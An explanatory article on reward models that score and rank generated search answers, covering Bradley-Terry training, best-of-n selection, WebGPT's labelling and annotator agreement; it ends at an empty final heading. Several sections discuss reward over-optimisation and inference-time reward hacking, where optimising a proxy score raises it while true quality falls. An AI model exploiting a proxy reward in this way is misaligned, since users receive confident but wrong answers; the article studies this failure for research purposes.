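# Reward models as proxies for human judgment when ranking generated answers by relevance and fluency

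## How a reward model scores and ranks answers

An AI search system answers a query in prose instead of returning a list of links. It retrieves web pages and passes text from them to a language model, which writes the answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so running it three times on one query gives three different answers. The system has to show one of them, and no person has time to pick the best one before the user expects a reply.

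A reward model is a neural network that takes in a query and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it on records of which of two answers people preferred. A system can then use the model to score several answers to a query and show the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the scores to train the language model that writes the answers. In both cases, the score is a proxy for human judgment, which would be too slow or too expensive to collect every time.

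A small invented case shows how this works. The query is "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and the system has generated these candidate answers:

- **A:** "Cooked rice is perfect for meal prep! Seal it in an airtight container and it stays fresh and safe in the fridge for up to two weeks. Add a splash of water before reheating to bring back the texture."
- **B:** "One day, by UK advice. US advice for leftovers is 3 to 4 days."
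- **C:** "Cooked rice freezes very well. Cool it quickly, divide it into small containers and freeze it within an hour of cooking. Defrost it in the fridge and reheat it until it is steaming hot."

Answer A is wrong under both UK and US guidance. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker* limits refrigerated rice to 24 hours, and the US Department of Agriculture's *Leftovers and Food Safety* limits leftovers to 3 to 4 days. Answer C matches the UK advice on freezing, but the user didn't ask about freezing.

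### Preference labels

A preference label records that a person preferred one of two answers to the same query, or found them equally good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes several ways to collect these labels. Paid annotators see two answers side by side and mark their preference on a scale, which may have five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Chatbots sometimes show users two replies and let them pick the better one. On the public site Arena, visitors vote between answers from two models. Comparisons are appealing because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

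Common practice records only which answer an annotator preferred, so someone who finds B vastly better than A usually contributes the same label as someone who finds it marginally better. For Llama 2, Meta also used the strength of the preference, training the reward model to separate the two scores by a wider gap when the preference was stronger. It dropped this method for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. The standard training method also doesn't use annotators' written reasons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, annotators justified their choices in a sentence or two, averaging 215 characters. A keyword search found "helpful", "useful", "instruction" or a related word in 16.5% of those justifications.

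The label is also only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is just the one the annotator preferred of those shown, and both may be wrong. Somebody who knows little about food safety could easily choose A over B because A is friendlier and more detailed.

### From a language model to one number

A language model represents the text it has processed so far as an internal list of numbers, typically thousands long. Its last layer normally converts that list into a probability for every possible next word. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a reward model this way for an early OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. *RRC* (2026) describes much the same design as one of the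 two mainstream types, in which the model processes the query and answer together and a linear projection of its final internal state gives the score.

Starting from a trained language model saves a lot of work because the network already encodes much about grammar and subject matter and only has to learn from the labels what people favour. Developers usually train on the labels only once, because repeated passes lead the network to memorise the examples.

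Preference labels contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that turns two scores into a predicted choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 100%. Suppose the trained model gives A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of −1. Then:

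- A over B: the difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73
- B over C: the difference is 2, and 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88
- A over C: the difference is 3, and 1 / (1 + e^−3) = 0.95

A has the highest score, so the system displays A, and the user reads that two-week-old rice is safe to eat.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 99 would produce the same three probabilities, so a score of 2 does not mean an answer is good, and one candidate would rank first even if all of them were bad. The third probability also follows from the other two. Odds of 2.7 to 1 for A over B, multiplied by odds of 7.4 to 1 for B over C, give odds of 20 to 1 for A over C, which is 95%. Lambert warns that measured human preferences may not be transitive. Annotators can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of three scores can reproduce.

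Showing only the top answer also discards the uncertainty in the scores. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, the same three scores give a 71% chance that a person would pick A as the best. The system always shows A, even though the scores imply that 29% of people would pick another answer.

### How the labels set the scores

Training sets the scores by reducing a cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels. For one pair of answers it is

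loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

where P is the predicted probability that a person prefers A, and y is the label: 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if the person preferred B, and ½ for a tie. With P at 0.73, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B gives 1.31. A tie gives 0.81, and that figure falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the two scores are equal. After each batch of labels an optimiser changes the network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the two scores is proportional to the gap between P and y, so here a vote for B moves them almost three times as hard as a vote for A.

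Nakano and colleagues gave ties a label of one half. Burges, Shaked and colleagues had already used this method to rank search results in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), though training on ties made little difference to accuracy in their test on artificial data.

Annotators can also rank a longer list at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt repeat the same answers many times, and shuffling them among pairs from other prompts made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch.

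If 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A, the average loss over those votes is lowest when P is 0.73, which means A scores one point more than B. Training has then worked as intended, because the scores predict the votes, but the model still ranks the wrong answer higher. More labels from similar annotators would only make the estimate of this gap more precise, whereas labels from people who had looked up the official advice would probably reverse it.

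### Relevance, fluency, groundedness and truth

Relevance is how well an answer addresses the query. Fluency is how grammatical, coherent and easy to follow the answer is. Groundedness is how well the retrieved text supports the answer's statements. Truth is whether those statements are correct, regardless of what the retrieved text contains.

Suppose the search brought back the British and American advice pages and also a cookery blog that gives a figure of two weeks. The three answers then compare as follows:

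| Answer | Relevance | Fluency | Groundedness | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (two weeks) | high | high | high | false | 2 |
| B (one day, or 3 to 4) | high | low | high | true | 1 |
| C (freezing) | low | high | high | true | −1 |

All three answers have support in the retrieved text, including A, which the blog supports. If the search had returned only the blog, only A would have had support, but this would not have changed which answers are true. Groundedness is still much easier to check than truth. Nakano and colleagues asked for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references, so that labellers could judge accuracy without researching every question from scratch. The word "trustworthy" is important because nothing else in that instruction would rule out the blog.

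A single score combines all of these qualities. As a simplification, we can treat each rice score as a weighted sum in which an answer gets one point each for relevance, fluency and truth if it has that quality. (Groundedness is the same for all three answers, so it doesn't affect the gaps between them.) A and B are both relevant, so the gap of 1 between them must be the weight on fluency minus the weight on truth. B and C are both true, so the gap of 2 between them must be the weight on relevance minus the weight on fluency. This reward model therefore gives the most weight to relevance, less to fluency and the least to truth. Nobody chose these weights; they resulted from the votes, and B would overtake A if truth came to weigh more than fluency. A real network doesn't simply add three terms, so it is harder to work out how it combines these qualities, but Lambert likewise argues that preference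 modelling at best compresses many dimensions of quality into one scalar.

Research suggests that people's ratings also reflect qualities nobody thought to name. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people state with the features of the AI responses they rate highly. Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest link to ratings. In later conversation turns, its weight was 1.84, compared with 1.12 for relevance and 0.83 for coherence. The weights also varied with the request, with length counting for more and relevance for less on controversial topics.

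These are loose tendencies, though. Weights estimated from the first turn predicted which response a participant preferred in only 54.8% of 17,908 later pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones and that no single feature could separate the two groups. It is therefore hard to predict how much a given reward model rewards fluency without measuring it.

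To train on truth directly, developers use outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked correct or incorrect instead of from preferences. These models suit mathematics and other fields where an answer key exists, but few search queries have one.

### Two uses of the score

In best-of-n selection, the system generates n candidate answers, scores each and keeps the top one, as in the rice example, where n was 3. This does not change the answering model, the language model that writes the answers. It does require more computation when answering, because the system must write n answers to show one. Nakano and colleagues used values of 4, 16 and 64 for n.

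In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores earlier, to change the answering model. The answering model writes answers to many queries, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the answering model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The three rice answers average 0.67. A is 1.33 above that average, B is 0.33 above and C is 1.67 below, so in the simplest version of the method the push towards answers like A is four times as strong as the push towards answers like B. A model that has received high scores for cheerful, confident detail on one subject may well write that way about others.

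Developers therefore hold the answering model back with a penalty. The optimiser maximises

average score − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started, and β is a number the developers choose. The penalty is there to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, and best-of-n selection is open to the same trouble.

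Nakano and colleagues call best-of-n selection "rejection sampling", while Lambert reserves the term for a training method in which developers select high-scoring answers and then fine-tune (further train) the answering model on them.

### Scorers that write out their judgment

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs only a number. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) compares it with two alternatives. An LLM judge is an off-the-shelf language model that is instructed to compare or grade answers but has no special training for the task. A generative reward model is trained for the task and writes an assessment before it gives a verdict.

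The terms "generative reward model" and "LLM judge" are not used consistently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common kind of generative reward model, and Lambert treats the two terms as synonyms. Some generative reward models also output a number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one class that learns to predict a label word and has a scalar output, and another that writes critiques. Training is probably the most workable dividing line, since a generative reward model has learned from examples of evaluation, while an LLM judge works mainly from its prompt.

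Scalar models take little compute to run and often do well on material close to their training data, but they don't explain why one answer scored higher than another. LLM judges have broad knowledge of the world, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* reports that they are prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* says that generative reward models handle unfamiliar data better than scalar models do, while Lambert reports that they tend to trail existing reward models on the standard tests. Both could be true, since a model can score lower on those tests and still lose less performance when the material changes. *RRC* adds that reinforcement learning went better when the generative reward model used more computation on its judgments, an option scalar models don't offer.

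For the rice query, a written assessment would at least give someone a chance to notice the two-week claim. Whether the scorer challenges the claim depends on its knowledge and whether it checks. Listing the criteria also does not settle how to weight them. The judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the responses. It does not specify how much creativity can make up for a given amount of inaccuracy.

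### Ranking pages that already exist

Search engines were learning to rank long before they generated answers, and the mathematics has barely changed. RankNet, a system built by Burges and colleagues at Microsoft, gave each web page a score for a query, put the difference between two scores through a sigmoid and trained on the cross-entropy loss. The data came from a commercial search engine and covered 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 pages each. The network received 569 measured features, many of them counts, rather than processing a page's text as a language model does. These features were drawn from such places as the title, the address, the body and the text of links to the page. Human raters marked some of the pages from 1 for a poor match to 5 for an excellent one.

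RankNet's training ratings were about relevance, whereas a preference label covers everything the annotator cared about, so a reward model's score has a broader and vaguer meaning. RankNet also ranked pages that already existed, so a bad ranker could only put a poor page too high. Website owners do write with search engines in mind, but that influence is slow and indirect, whereas in reinforcement learning the score directly shapes the next batch of answers.

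A page of links also lets the user skip the first result, and search researchers built that into their measures of quality. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes one such measure, discounted cumulative gain, in which a result at position i with relevance label l contributes (2^l − 1) / log(1 + i), so results near the top count most. RankNet's loss instead approximates the number of pairs in the wrong order, wherever in the list they fall. In Burges's illustration, one relevant page drops three places from the top and another, further down, climbs five. The number of misordered pairs falls from thirteen to eleven, although the first few results have got worse. His later method, LambdaRank, corrects for this by scaling the gradient for each pair by how much swapping the two pages would change the quality measure.

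The standard Bradley-Terry loss for reward models has no such correction. A system that shows a single answer needs one more than a system that shows a list, because only the top position counts. Suppose an informed person would rank the answers in the rice example B, A, C. The reward model orders two of the three pairs correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 67%, but it ranks A above B, so the user sees A instead of B.

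## What theory and simulation say about picking the top-scored answer

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus an error, which may be positive or negative. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore favours both good answers and answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. As a result, the winning score is too high on average, even if the errors average out to zero across all answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most, and so pays too much.

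The top-scored answer can be better than the average candidate even when its score is too high, so overrating alone doesn't make selection harmful. Whether selection leads to over-optimisation depends mostly on the reward model's errors among the very highest scores.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose that, across all the answers a system might write to one query, score and quality are jointly normal (Gaussian): each follows a bell curve, and they have a correlation of r. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, an answer that scores s has an expected quality of r × s. Best-of-n selection picks the highest of n scores, so

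expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

| Candidates (n) | Expected top score | Gain in quality, r = 0.5 | Gain in quality, r = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 |

A reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality when their errors are independent of quality and vary just as much. If one point is a standard deviation of quality, the top-scored of 16 candidates then scores 2.50 points above average. Half of that gain is error, but the candidate is still 1.25 points better than average.

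Quality never falls in this model, but each additional candidate adds less. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises the expected top score by 0.74 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by only 0.58 and requires 48 more answers.

The correlation between reward and true quality has to hold among answers to the same query. A reward model that scores answers to easy queries high and answers to hard ones low may track quality well across a whole dataset and still be useless for ranking the answers to a single query. If reward and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, the model orders a pair of answers correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 67% at r = 0.5 and 75% at r = 0.71.

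### When more candidates make the answer worse

The Gaussian result changes if very large errors are common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are independent of quality but have a much heavier tail than quality does. As the score required for selection rises, the expected quality of the selected answers returns to the average for unselected answers, because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a superb answer. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

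Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models and found that they mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. That makes heavy tails a less likely culprit, at least for those models. Light tails are only reassuring if the errors are independent of quality, however, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in answers within one standard deviation of the average. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers. (The paper puts the limiting quality at the average, though it actually works out at one standard deviation above. Either way, selection runs into a ceiling.)

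Quality can also fall when every distribution involved is Gaussian. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give right and wrong answers separate bell curves. Right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers have a wider spread. One can see how this might happen with the rice query: right answers all have to give much the same figure, while a wrong one can be anything from garbled to charming. With few candidates the higher average wins. With many, the top score increasingly comes from the wider curve, and the system shows a wrong answer. The crossover comes at roughly

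n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, then n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula is rough because it omits smaller terms, such as the share of candidates that are right, but it suggests that a single value of n is unlikely to be safe for all queries.

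Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs, each made up of a maths or coding problem and a model that answered it 10,000 times. They scored the answers with six reward models. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also proved that best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model can get worse once n passes a threshold. Maths problems have answer keys, though, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

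Pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of how well picking the top-scored answer works with many candidates. In Yano and colleagues' model, it determines whether a second candidate helps, while the extreme tails determine what happens when the number of candidates is large. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the top scores to the worst 5%. It still orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, but the system shows one of those worst answers whenever the candidates include any. This happens 19% of the time with 4 candidates, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

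Khalaf and colleagues simulated a milder version with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, reversing the relation between score and quality only among the top-scoring answers. When the top 5% were affected, a softer rule that picks answers at random but favours higher scores did better than plain best-of-n from about n = 50. The softer rule's expected quality was 10% higher, but tuning the rule required a sample of answers with known true quality.

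Yano and colleagues' alternative needs no such sample. It stops generating candidates when the pattern of scores suggests that wrong answers will soon outscore correct ones. This helped where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but not where it was still rising. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautious the selection rule is for each query, and recommends more caution when scores are heavy-tailed. The term has a different meaning here than in Kwa and colleagues' work. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1.

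### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers usually plot quality against KL divergence instead of n, because reinforcement learning has no n. For best-of-n selection the standard formula, using natural logarithms, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula comes from the answers' percentile ranks. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any rank u between 0 and 1, whereas the best of n has the density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers. The log n part is constant, and the average of log u is −1/n, which supplies the rest.

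Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model outputs only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, selection can at most turn every answer into "yes". The KL divergence therefore can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the candidates are unlikely to include duplicates, which should usually be the case for paragraph-length answers.

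### A large model in place of people

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with scores from a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. Finally, they optimised answers against the proxy scores and measured how the gold scores changed.

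The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score, R, with

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method, and β is not the penalty weight used in reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

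Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labelled comparisons both raised gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Changing the size of the answering model barely moved the peak in gold score. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

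Independent Gaussian noise can't explain the fall in quality, since under such noise quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and selection keeps favoring longer answers after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise think the proxy's errors depend on quality.

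The hump also appears without a gold reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to write summaries directly from preference labels, with no separate reward model, and had GPT-4 judge the results. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in d fitted it about equally well.

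### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a large stock of possible answers, whose qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each query makes a random fraction p of them relevant. Developers have M comparisons and may move the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most K. Whatever method they use, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

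σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain once using K and once using M. The bound using K follows from a general inequality, which says that the average of any function f after optimisation is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before optimisation. Let f be t times the difference between an answer's quality and the average quality, for some positive t. Before optimisation, the choice of answer is unrelated to quality, so if qualities are normally distributed, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

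The bound in M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average no more than 2pM are relevant to a given query. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, a system finds the best relevant answer among those compared, and that answer's expected quality is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one sets the limit.

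Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly attainable. If annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, they can rank those answers completely, and for large budgets the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. Random errors in the labels don't change the upper bound. Ordinary best-of-n selection also does well when the scores are perfect. With 16 candidates it gains 1.77σ, compared with a bound of 1.92σ at that KL divergence.

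More labels raise the ceiling slowly. If the amount of data is the limiting factor and p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ. Setting p to 1 is generous because it assumes every answer in the comparisons is relevant to every query. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the same increase raises the ceiling by 32%, from 2.47σ to 3.26σ.

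The amount of data may not be the limiting term. At n = 64, K is 3.17, and with p = 1 a dozen comparisons would be enough to make K the smaller term. No real reward model could be trained adequately on a dozen comparisons, as Gao and colleagues' near-random proxies show. The formula gives an upper limit on what labels could achieve, and an actual reward model may fall far short of it.

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers apiece and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. As M grew, these peaks followed a curve of the form a + b√(log M), which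 explained 97.2% to 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% to 96.3% after random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

These results are strong evidence that returns diminish sharply. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, growth proportional to M explained only 57% of the variation, while growth proportional to √M explained 80%. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is weaker. It explained 99.2% for that proxy, but plain log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. But a and b were fitted freely, so the fits test the shape of the curve and not the height of the ceiling. The 11% is therefore a theoretical result that nobody has measured. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, which wasn't true for any of the four prompts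 that Aouad and colleagues checked.

### Where a gold model differs from a person

Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the winner was "A sponge", which is right and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a tornado, at −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, at 0.55. Because the pothole's gold score is higher than the sponge's, the change from sponge to pothole counts as an improvement in the simulation.

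Such simulations measure how far a small model's scores depart from those of a larger "gold" model. They leave out the difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. In the rice example, a gold model trained on the same votes would also score answer A highest. Selection could then yield more and more charming versions of the two-week claim while the gold score kept rising.

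Simulated label noise is also easier to deal with than many human errors. Aouad and colleagues' noise is independent from one pair to the next, so it averages out as labels accumulate, while a shared taste for long or friendly answers does not. Gold models and proxies are both language models, so they may also share blind spots, which could make the proxies look more reliable than they would if compared with people.

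Search adds a further difficulty because a person can open the cited pages and find that they don't support the answer, whereas the gold models scored only the prompt and the response. Also, about a third of Aouad and colleagues' training prompts concerned coding. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in the WebGPT setting, but only human judges can establish whether people prefer the selected answers. Nakano and colleagues had already tested WebGPT's best-of-64 answers with human judges.

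## WebGPT, an experiment with human comparisons of search answers

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. People compared pairs of these answers, and Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on their choices. People also judged the answers that the reward model selected.

### How GPT-3 searched

GPT-3 handled only text, so the team built a browser that showed web pages as text and accepted typed commands. The model could send a query to Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, search within a page or quote a passage. Quoting a passage saved it as a reference, along with the page's title and domain. When the model ended its search or reached a limit, it wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotes.

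Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One was why we decided that certain words were "bad". The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from those sites.

The team first taught GPT-3 the browser commands by training it to imitate contractors, who had answered about 6,000 questions with a graphical version of the browser, taking around 15 minutes per question. This imitation model was the starting point for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. It came in three sizes, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

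### How labellers compared two answers

The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of them and kept the rest for evaluation. A comparison took about ten minutes. The labeller worked through these steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or wasn't suitable to answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any references the answer relied on.
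4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

The final rating had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. The instructions asked labellers to use their best judgment but to consider roughly these criteria, in descending order of priority:

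1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it gives additional helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could count for more in extreme cases

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final rating, and they merged "much better" with "better". For most of the project, labellers could skip everything except the final rating in 90% of comparisons. The team also tried training the model to predict some of the other judgments, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The model therefore had to learn from labellers' preferences between answers how much unsupported claims mattered.

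Labellers did no independent research. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. So a labeller who trusted the cookery blog in the rice example would have no reason to mark answer A's two-week claim as unsupported.

WebGPT's written priorities don't quite match the reasons its labellers gave. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 50 of the optional justifications from WebGPT's labellers and 50 from experts they hired in fields such as biology, law and history. Ease of following was the most common deciding factor in both groups, although coherence is only fourth on WebGPT's list. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and WebGPT's labellers in 20. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the labellers'. The two groups judged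 different questions, and labellers who chose to write a justification may not be typical, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But coherence evidently decided many comparisons despite its low place in the instructions. One plausible reason is that two answers often look equally well supported, so labellers have to choose between them on a criterion further down the list.

The demonstrations and comparisons also came from a small group of 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and the busiest five supplied about half of the data. The human preferences in this experiment are therefore largely those of a handful of trained people.

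### What 73% agreement means for accuracy

Two labellers comparing the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. Labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. These rates are normal for such work. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions.

It's tempting to conclude that no reward model could score above 73% on these labels, but that is wrong. Suppose that, for each pair, a share q of labellers would choose the more popular answer. Two random labellers then agree with probability

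q² + (1 − q)²

while a model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random labeller with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, 73% agreement implies a q of 0.84, so a perfect predictor of popular opinion would reach 84%. Now suppose that labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, but the best possible accuracy is now 73% too. Every other pattern of disagreement gives a ceiling between these two. Ignoring the complication of ties, a flawless reward model would therefore appear to be wrong on somewhere between 16% and 27% of single labels.

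Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who followed the same rule with a lot of random error, and trained a simple model on their labels. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. Comparing a person with a consistent model involves one person's random errors instead of two people's. Agreement between annotators still predicted model performance, with a correlation of 0.48 across simulations, and models that lacked information the annotators used could fall below the agreement rate.

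Agreement is a weaker guide to whether labellers are right. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that the average annotator's accuracy against the true label is at most about the square root of the agreement rate. Here that limit is 0.85. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so the agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If one annotator being right never makes the other less likely to be right, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. The theorem gives no lower limit on accuracy. If every labeller trusted the cookery blog, they might agree perfectly and all be wrong.

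Models that score answers have stayed well below the 73% ceiling on WebGPT's data. Xu, Song and colleagues retrained two fairly small language models on the public comparisons, and these picked the preferred answer 55% to 62% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer scored 52% when one answer was human-written and 57% when a model had written both. A larger reward model from *UltraFeedback* (2023), trained on AI feedback and not on WebGPT's comparisons, reached 65.2%. The test sets differ, so the gap between 62% and 65.2% may not mean much. But all of these scores are too far below the ceiling for noisy labels to be the whole explanation.

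Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4. If these trends continued, ten times as many comparisons would add 6 points, and a model ten times as large would add 1.3. At ten minutes per comparison, gaining 1.8 points by going from 16,000 comparisons to 32,000 would take almost 2,700 hours of labelling.

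*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that randomly flipping training labels barely changed reward models' performance until 30% to 40% of the labels had been flipped. Real disagreement among annotators is harder to handle. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two answers in a pair by similar margins whether annotators agreed or disagreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A large gap between two scores is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on which answer is better.

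### How much selection improved the answers

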